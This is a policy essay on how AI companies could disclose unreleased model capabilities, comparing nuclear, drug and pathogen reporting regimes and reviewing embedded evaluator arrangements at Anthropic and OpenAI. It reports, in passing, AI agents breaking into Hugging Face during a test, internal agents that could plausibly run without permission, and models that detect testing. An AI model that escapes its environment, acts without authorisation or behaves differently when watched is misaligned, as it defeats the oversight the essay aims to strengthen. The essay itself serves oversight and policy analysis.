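The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both nuclear plants and nuclear material. A company needs permission to build a reactor and to operate it, so the NRC knows about a plant years before it sells any electricity. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements* lists separate rules for plants and for several kinds of radioactive material, and some of these rules apply to people who don't have a reactor. The NRC can refuse or suspend a licence and order a reactor to shut down.

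The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires an operator that declares an emergency to tell state or local agencies first and then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), within an hour of the declaration. The operator has four hours to report a shutdown that the plant's safety limits require, and eight hours to report a condition that seriously degrades the plant. The eight-hour deadline also covers near misses, meaning conditions that could have prevented a safety system from working. After any such report, the operator must keep the NRC informed and immediately pass on "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". AI regulators could adopt this last requirement with almost no change in wording.

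The NRC publishes most of these reports but keeps security details confidential. It says the reports let it act quickly to protect the public and provide accurate information when people are worried.

NRC's *Reporting requirements* require one class of enrichment plant to report a theft of nuclear material, or a suspected attempt, within an hour of discovering it. The state AI laws require a report of stolen weights only after the theft has led to death or injury.

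Under an eight-hour deadline of this kind, OpenAI would have had to report its monitoring alarm of 27 June 2026 to a regulator by 28 June, 13 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The regulator would still have had to recognise that the alarm was important. The reactor rules limit the number of reports by exempting some events, such as the failure of a single part when its backup was working. An AI rule would need similar exceptions.

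### How Iraq hid its nuclear programme

NRC rules apply to companies that seek licences, whereas international inspectors have to deal with governments that may hide what they're doing. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all their nuclear material. Before the 1990s, IAEA inspectors mostly checked sites that governments had declared.

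Iraq was a party to the treaty, and inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. The former inspector Thorne (1992) writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the facilities they checked occupied little more than a quarter of the site. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA much greater powers, and inspectors found secret programmes to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Iraq eventually admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) point out in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* that some of the secret work had gone on in buildings next to the ones the inspectors were visiting.

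Asking Iraq again didn't help much. Its declaration of 27 April 1991 left out its main enrichment and weapons sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors found them partly through evidence that Iraq had not chosen to provide. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up buried equipment just after the first inspection team left. At Tarmiya, inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for a factory that supposedly made transformers. Iraq was using electromagnets to enrich uranium, a method that the United States had abandoned decades earlier and that some commentators called obsolete. Thorne concluded that inspectors should not rule out any method.

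In 1992 the IAEA began asking governments to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it. Until then, they could wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing agreements. The protocol lets inspectors enter any building on a declared site and gives them information about a country's wider nuclear work, including its future plans. If they find an inconsistency, they can ask for access elsewhere. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that this includes undeclared sites at short notice, and that inspectors can take environmental samples there. Such a sample, taken by wiping a surface with a cloth, can contain traces of enriched uranium that nobody reported.

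According to the IAEA, the protocol and the older safeguards together let it judge whether a country has undeclared material and whether declared material is missing. But the IAEA can't shut anything down, and must take its findings to governments and the Security Council. Much of the information it receives is confidential.

The protocol is also voluntary, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung explains. By March 2009, 85 countries without nuclear weapons had adopted one, but Iran and five other treaty members with more than one nuclear facility had not. Rosenthal and colleagues write that negotiators also made concessions to reduce the burden on industry. For example, governments must report exports of specialised nuclear equipment but not imports, and the lists omit equipment that also has ordinary uses. They credit the agreement partly to American leadership and shared alarm about Iraq. Even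 so, the agreement took six years, and companies could train many generations of AI models in that time.

### Viruses and experiments

In the United States, a laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before it can keep certain dangerous viruses, bacteria or toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the programme. They approve the laboratory's people and premises for particular agents, and can suspend its registration if the laboratory breaks the rules. The laboratory must report a theft, loss or release immediately. Details of which laboratories hold which agents are largely confidential, since terrorists could use them.

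Keeping track of viruses doesn't necessarily reveal what researchers are doing with them. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each produced a version of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health helped pay for both projects. The researchers worked in high-security laboratories, but the main debate about whether the knowledge was worth the danger began only when they tried to publish.

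In December 2011 a board that advises the US government recommended that the journals leave out important details. It reversed this recommendation the following March, after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in 2012. The Dutch government also made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could publish. These decisions could affect how many people learned the method, but the viruses already existed. The release reports in the state AI laws have much the same weakness, since staff may have been using a model for months before its release.

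American officials then moved their reviews earlier. A March 2012 policy required agencies to look for risky experiments in research they were funding. In October 2014 the government paused funding for some work on influenza and two coronaviruses. It ended the pause in 2017 and introduced a new review of proposals before they were funded. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. In the meantime, they were to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading.

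The order also called for a plan to deal with research that receives no federal money. Private laboratories must register dangerous agents too, but a review tied to grants doesn't cover experiments that can be done without them. A similar review for AI would miss almost everything, because private investors and customers pay for the leading models.

| | Drugs (US) | Reactors (US) | International nuclear safeguards | Pathogens (US) |
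|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers disclosure? | Plans for a human trial; signs of danger | Building a plant; holding material; faults | Holding nuclear material; planning a plant; wider nuclear work under the protocol | Holding a listed agent; proposing certain experiments for funding |
| Who is told? | FDA and doctors testing the drug | NRC; state or local agencies in an emergency | IAEA | Two federal agencies; the funding agency |
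| What stays confidential? | Usually even the existence of an IND | Security details | Much of the information from governments | Who holds which agents |
| What can the authority stop? | The trial | Construction, operation or possession | Nothing directly | Possession; federal funding |

### What should trigger disclosure for AI?

Most of the duties in the table are triggered by something recognisable, such as a patient, a quantity of uranium or a virus in a freezer. For AI, the main candidates for a trigger are computing power, a training run and internal use.

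Computing power is the closest parallel to uranium. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so a data centre that used more power than its owner could explain might look as suspicious to an inspector as Tarmiya. But the same chips can train a model one day and serve customers the next, so a company that does both could easily explain high electricity use. A threshold based on computing power can also miss progress made in other ways, much as inspectors who looked only for modern methods of enrichment would have missed Iraq's electromagnets.

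Uranium theft is also easier to detect than the theft of a model's weights. Stolen uranium is missing from the owner's inventory, but a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft.

A training run is more like an experiment. The company plans it in advance and knows when it will begin, so it could easily notify a regulator first. But nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, whereas the H5N1 researchers knew what they were trying to make. A notice could therefore give little more than the size of the run, the security around it and the tests planned for later. Like the IAEA's change in 1992, it would still be useful because officials would know that a project existed and could ask about it afterwards.

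Using an AI model inside the company is the closest equivalent to giving a drug to its first patient. The company has a finished or nearly finished model and some test results, and is about to let the model affect things outside the test. Before that, it could file something like an investigational new drug application (IND), stating what the model can do, which systems it will be able to reach, who may use it, and how staff will stop it if something goes wrong.

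Deciding when use begins is difficult. OpenAI's prototype broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that exempted testing would have missed it. A better rule would require the filing before a model first runs with access to the company's own systems, or in a test environment from which it might plausibly reach the internet. This seems the best main trigger of the three, supplemented by a short notice when training starts and rapid incident reports like those for reactors.

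If Anthropic had filed on 24 February 2026, the day its staff began using Mythos Preview, a regulator would have known about the model 42 days before the public did. Adding a 30-day wait would have delayed staff use until 26 March without shortening the regulator's visibility lag any further. The wait would have been worthwhile only if officials could have used those 30 days to find a problem.

### How AI is different

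AI models are much more general than drugs or reactors. An investigational new drug (IND) application describes who will take a drug, at what dose and what the researchers hope to learn. Staff at an AI company might use one model to write code, design experiments and look for security flaws on the same day, so a list of approved uses would be out of date almost immediately. Limits on access would last longer. A company could state in advance which networks, accounts and training systems a model may reach, then report any breach within hours, much as a reactor operator does when a reactor goes outside its approved safety limits.

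AI also moves much faster than medicine. A 30-day wait is less than 1 per cent of a 10-year drug trial programme, but 29 per cent of the 15 weeks between the start of internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. If capability doubled every month, it would double once during the wait.

Even medical regulators want to move faster. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) announced a pilot programme in which outside research institutions help companies prepare for first human trials by advising them on toxicology, manufacturing and trial design. Outside experts could similarly advise AI companies while a model is still in training, leaving less work to do when the company wants to start using it.

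The lack of agreed tests is a bigger problem. Drug regulators have standard animal tests for toxicity, and nuclear engineers can measure temperature and radiation. AI developers have no accepted test that shows a model is safe to use on a company's own systems, and some models can detect when they are being tested. The drug in the TGN1412 trial passed the accepted tests but worked in a way they didn't capture, and tests could easily miss a new AI capability in the same way.

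Copying all of the FDA's powers would therefore be risky. The agency can put a trial on hold because it has too little information to assess the risk, which is reasonable when everyone knows what information to provide. An AI regulator could stop almost any advanced model on the same ground. Until better tests exist, the FDA's power to act on an immediate and substantial danger would be safer to copy.

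Drug companies also have a strong reason to cooperate, because they usually want the FDA's permission to sell the drug later, which requires trial data the agency will accept. A laboratory that never plans to sell its model wouldn't have this incentive. If it wanted to hide the model, its regulator would be in a position much like that of the inspectors at Tuwaitha, who checked only the buildings on the list. However, a government can pass a law that lets it search a company on its own territory, while the IAEA needed a war and a Security Council resolution to search Iraq properly.

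## What does it cost to disclose an unreleased capability?

Disclosure can do harm, which is why the FDA keeps drug companies' applications and commercial information confidential and the IAEA protects much of what governments tell it. If an AI company describes an unreleased model, its rivals may learn trade secrets, and attackers may learn what AI makes possible or whose model to steal. News that one company is ahead may also make the others hurry and take fewer precautions. The harm depends heavily on what the company reports. Publishing a training method could give away years of work, while a single test score would not reveal the method but might still alarm a competitor.

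### Results and methods

A company can describe what its model does without explaining how it built the model. In its plan for automated research, the Institute for Progress asks companies to publish both kinds of information. It wants scores on long tasks, which would show rivals how good a model is. It also wants to know what data companies train on and how they divide computing between pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets feedback. Those details would help a rival build a similar model, and hospitals and software makers don't need them.

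News of a result can be valuable to a rival even without the method. Suppose a company is considering a $100 million project that would bring in $300 million if it worked, and thinks the chance of success is 20 per cent. The expected return is $60 million, so the company doesn't start. If it then hears that another laboratory has succeeded, it might raise its estimate to 60 per cent, which makes the expected return $180 million. The project is then worth starting, even though the company still has to find a method.

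The institute considers the commercial and geopolitical worries manageable. It thinks most or all of the leading companies in the United States and China already understand the industry's general technical figures, so publishing them is unlikely to change who is ahead. It also notes that openness used to be normal. As recently as 2022, Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to its size, data and computing power.

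This is plausible for routine figures. But the institute makes an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs, particularly ones that foreign companies don't know about, and a large unreleased gain may well be one. So its reassurance is weakest for the models that outsiders most need to know about. A company with such a model would do better to disclose the result and keep the method secret.

### A warning about encryption

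In the second half of 2026, AI companies had to decide several times how much to reveal about attacks on cryptography, and they published some in full. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use.

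On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of post-quantum cryptography. They included a new attack, but threatening today's systems would take quantum computing of "astronomical proportions", according to *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026).

The companies were much more careful about weaknesses in encryption that people already rely on. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses were in the mathematics itself and had always existed. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the official post-quantum standards were unaffected. They did not name the vulnerable algorithms, explain their methods or say exactly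 when they found the weaknesses.

Without those dates, nobody outside can calculate the visibility lag. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that AI companies had been talking privately to the government since the summer, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The NSA warned the public on 2 December. If the companies mentioned these weaknesses in their first conversations, the public waited between 10 and 23 weeks.

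Even a vague warning gives attackers information. A foreign intelligence agency that had thought the mathematics was sound now knows that AI can find weaknesses in it. More details came out within days. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affected "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", the methods that most websites use to set up secure connections. VandeHei then reported that the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. An attacker could learn from this that computing power was the main remaining obstacle.

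But defenders could also act on the warning. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had expected to take several years to switch their systems, now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

That could still be almost seven months after the public warning. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. A Chinese laboratory with that lag could repeat a summer discovery by December. Even if the lag is eight months, as the Institute for Progress estimates, the laboratory could repeat it by late May, before the two companies must finish switching. It would still need enough computing power to carry out an attack, and getting that might take much longer. But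 the response is slow enough that another few months of silence could have done more damage than the warning did.

Some of the damage can't be repaired. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. If someone recorded a hospital's traffic in 2025, switching to new encryption in 2027 won't protect the patients whose data was recorded. Publishing methods for breaking the old encryption therefore remains dangerous even after everyone has switched.

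Vagueness also did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets, and Geo News reports a dramatic fall in the value of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. Anthropic published its attack on certain lattices two days before the NSA told people to switch to post-quantum cryptography, much of which uses lattices. This timing could easily have led readers to conclude that the new encryption was the broken kind. Goldwasser and the two companies later explained that the discoveries were unrelated. A warning should include facts like this from the start, since they help defenders a great deal with almost no benefit to attackers.

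### Careful disclosure or slower research?

Reuters' sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei is less sure that all of them did. The sources also said the NSA was considering further measures: security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limits on customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses, and a first look for the NSA at any significant discovery. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements.

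Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, thinks careful disclosure is essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, especially if people need time to assess it and protect themselves, but she opposes slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a system because many experts have tried and failed to break it. If legitimate researchers stop trying, adversaries can still find the weaknesses, since nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument is standard among cryptographers.

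Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which supports her view. If two companies can do it, a third probably can too. Their findings are weaker evidence about laboratories that are further behind, because Anthropic and OpenAI have models of similar strength.

However, VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Each new attack the laboratories discover is another they must protect from theft, so a short pause to improve security would make sense. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

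A long pause is harder to defend. One source told Reuters that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months, which is about two thirds of a 90-day lead. The government could also classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from seeing it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects foreign companies to continue the research that Americans can't do. The US government tried to control strong encryption in the 1990s and failed.

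The pause may also discourage companies from reporting what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings and the government asked them to stop, while a laboratory that told nobody could have continued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts that the government should decide who sees such work and when, but other companies may be less willing. If reporting is voluntary and tends to bring restrictions, those restrictions will fall mostly on the most cautious companies. This is a good argument for requiring the same reports from every company.

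### How knowing a rival's strength can add to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to study how information affects a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

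Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and cutting corners helps less.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would do better by changing its own safety level while the others kept theirs. They compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's.

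In a race between two teams, A and B, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, if the teams know nothing, one that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. The cut also adds one point of disaster risk in the half of races the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

Now suppose A has a capability of 1.5 and B has 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that number. A wins with a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 per cent.

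If both capabilities are public, B can see that it is only 0.3 behind. If A chose a safety level of 0.9, B could win by choosing slightly less than 0.6. A therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where B can't overtake it even by abandoning all precautions, and this raises the risk of disaster to 70 per cent.

News of a large lead has the opposite effect. If A has 1.8 and B has 0.6, A accepts a 10 per cent risk when it doesn't know how far behind B is. Once it knows, A can take every precaution and still win.

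The next table averages over all possible capabilities, using the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (*µ*) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 77.8% | 66.7% |

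AI companies test their own models, so the last two columns are the most relevant to a disclosure rule. With two bitter rivals, making capabilities public adds about 8 percentage points of risk, or 15 if capability matters more. With five teams, it adds almost no risk because the race is already so dangerous. In the last row, where enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private.

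The model leaves out some of what people fear about race signalling. Each team's capability is fixed, so a team that learns it is behind can't raise more money, buy more chips or copy the leader. That may make disclosure look safer than it is. But the model also leaves out possible benefits of disclosure, because it has no hospitals that could prepare for a new capability and no government that could enforce a minimum safety level. Armstrong and his co-authors mention that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to agree to slow down.

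Rivals also already know a fair amount about each other. If the Institute for Progress is right that they know most of the industry's general figures, publishing these would mainly inform everyone else and barely affect the race. News of an unexpected gain that leaves two companies almost level is riskier. Even then, a warning to defenders can describe the kind of attack a model makes possible without giving exact scores that show how close the companies are.

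### Telling fewer people, or telling them less

Companies and governments can reduce all of these costs, but each way of doing so takes something from the public.

| Method | Trade secrets | Security | Race signalling | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to government only | Safer | Safer, unless someone steals or leaks the report | Less | The warning itself, and any way to judge the government's response |
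| Redact the methods | Safer | Safer | Little change | The means to check the claim |
| Delay publication | Safer, as secrets lose value | Safer if defenders finish first | Less | Time to prepare |
| Publish only industry totals | Safer | Slightly safer | Less, if there are many companies | Knowledge of which company has the capability |

The Institute for Progress generally prefers public disclosure but accepts that some very sensitive information should go only to the government. The NSA is a natural place to report a weakness in encryption because few others have the expertise to understand it. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it may want to keep a weakness secret and use it. In this case it did warn the public, sooner than the companies had anticipated. A rule could make such warnings less dependent on the NSA's goodwill by requiring companies to send the same report to an agency whose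 main job is defence.

The public also can't easily find out what officials do with reports to government. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public realises, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how officials handled the encryption problem. The public can't learn from any dangerous model that officials have stopped, or object if they stopped a harmless one.

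Redaction works best when defenders can act without the missing details, as a bank can when it replaces RSA. But outside cryptographers need those details to check how urgent the problem is. An independent evaluator with access to the full report and a right to publish could partly make up for their lack of access. The joint statement's omission of the discovery dates seems less justified. The dates wouldn't help anyone break encryption, although they might show rivals how large a lead the companies had. The companies could publish them once that lead no longer matters, so people could at least learn how long the warning took.

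The harm from delaying disclosure depends largely on what the company holds back. If it immediately tells people which systems to replace and publishes the attack later, defenders lose little. If it delays the warning too, the whole delay adds to the visibility lag. Software makers often agree on a date for publishing a flaw that gives them time to patch it first. But a fixed date is risky for encryption, because adversaries have recorded old messages that the published method could let them read. Some methods may have to stay secret for as long as those messages are worth reading.

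Publishing an industry total hides a company's capability only if enough others contribute. Suppose A and B from the earlier example reported their capabilities to a regulator, which published the total of 2.7. A could subtract its own 1.5 and find that B has 1.2, and B could do the same. The regulator would have recreated the public-information race while telling everyone else very little. With five companies, each could work out only the average of the other four. But few companies are near the frontier, and the more laggards a regulator adds to the total, the less anyone can learn about the leader from it.

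## How can outsiders check what a laboratory says about an unreleased model?

A regulator who receives a report on an unreleased model still has to check whether it is true, and how hard that is depends on what the company claims. It is fairly easy to check that a model can do something, such as find unknown flaws in a web browser. It is harder to check that a model can't do something, such as help a beginner make a dangerous virus. It is harder still to check that the company has no stronger model.

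One success is enough to show that a model can do something. When Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in Firefox, Mozilla's engineers could confirm that each one was real. An outsider who suspects that people did most of the work can ask to watch the model attempt a new task.

An evaluator trying to show that a model can't do something has to rely on failed attempts, which prove much less than successes do. Suppose a model succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts to break into a certain kind of network. An evaluator who runs 100 independent attempts has a 37 per cent chance of seeing every one fail (0.99<sup>100</sup>). A thief who ran the same model 1,000 times would almost certainly get in at least once. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent attempts all fail, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that the success rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 3 per cent after 100 attempts.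 That limit applies only to the tools, time and instructions the model had in the test, and someone else might get more out of it.

No test of a model can show that the laboratory doesn't have a better one. To check, an evaluator would have to examine the laboratory's chips, its stored files and what its staff are working on. A laboratory could mislead people by showing them its second-best model and answering every question about it honestly. Nuclear inspectors had the same trouble in Iraq before 1991, when they checked the buildings the government had declared and missed its secret weapons program.

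Defenders mostly need to know what a model can do. A hospital, for example, can check its backups without proof that a laboratory has nothing stronger. But a government that decides to leave a model alone relies on the two claims that are harder to check.

### METR's assessment of four companies

In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried out a way of checking models inside the companies that build them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

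METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose in its public report. At the top of the public report, METR says that, except where noted, no company removed anything important to the conclusions. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started running without permission on a small scale, but could not have withstood a serious effort to stop them.

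This procedure suits unreleased models because outsiders examine the company at regular intervals instead of waiting for a launch. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls it much more promising for judging the risk of misbehaving AI than the usual assessment of one model at release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing only the model also can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it, and many risks depend on such procedures.

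METR's assessment was too slow to serve as a warning, because the report was published on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended. A company's strongest model can also change during an assessment. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, eight days after METR started.

The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but could not veto it. METR also acknowledges, however, that any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. If one had left because METR found something alarming, the public would have read a report on three companies without knowing there had been a fourth. METR could prevent this next time by announcing the participants at the start.

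METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. For example, it contested relatively few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR still stands by its conclusions.

### What Anthropic lets METR publish

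An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a laboratory with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a METR team had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate.

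Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

These terms are better than the earlier ones, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, but it redacted nothing.

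In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Under the new terms, METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to tell readers about the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

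The public still learned something from the assessment that Anthropic's own report had left out. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below twofold, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speedup above twofold plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the company's leading indicators.

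The figure of 1.97 is less than 2, but anyone relying on the public version would have wanted to know how close it was, because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is also a doubling of the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Both times, METR weakened a reassuring claim that outsiders could hardly have tested by themselves.

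But readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine it. If the evidence were public, other researchers could argue for a different interpretation.

Anthropic also declined a request for the full assessment from Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons. On 4 December Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy within a week. He accepts that there is a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but points out that a company can still show them to a committee in private. His argument is the stronger one. A committee might leak the material, but Anthropic already lets METR read it, and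 Parliament has the advantage over METR that Anthropic did not pick it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

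Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, including when OpenAI's own staff are using the models. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

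METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which is fair, but it may still be useful.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only. They will report publicly on released models but may not publish any results about internal-only ones. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

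OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for extra access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it accepts no payment beyond computing costs and the use of equipment and office space.

| Arrangement | Access | Who can redact? | Who can delay or block publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
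| METR's assessment of four companies | Most capable internal models | Each company, for its own information | No company had a veto, but each could withdraw silently |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like | Anthropic | Anthropic has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff | OpenAI | OpenAI can ask for a delay, and can refuse to confirm what staff said |
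| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one internal-only | OpenAI | OpenAI can ask for a delay, and bars results on internal-only models |

Critics want outside evaluators to have much more access at OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She said talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

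Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish, partly because they feared that evaluators' staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to bar people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but leave fewer people able to compare laboratories, and comparison is one of the best ways to notice that a company's account of itself is odd. One of Reuters' sources pointed out that the information companies most want to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

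A rule could distinguish training methods from capabilities more carefully than the current agreements do. Companies could redact their training methods, but evaluators would be free to publish what an internal-only model can do, or at least to warn the people it endangers.

### Verifiers with a licence

Companies agreed to all of these arrangements voluntarily. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He thinks an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit.

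Gyges seems too pessimistic about METR's willingness to criticise. He wrote in September, before METR published its findings on Anthropic's research, which contradicted the company on a sensitive point. But he is right about METR's limited authority. If Anthropic cancelled the arrangement, METR could complain publicly but could not insist on staying.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the House, would give some evaluators legal backing. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire an independent verifier licensed by a new official in the Department of Commerce. The verifier would continually assess whether the company was reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. It could see unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it concluded that a model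 posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

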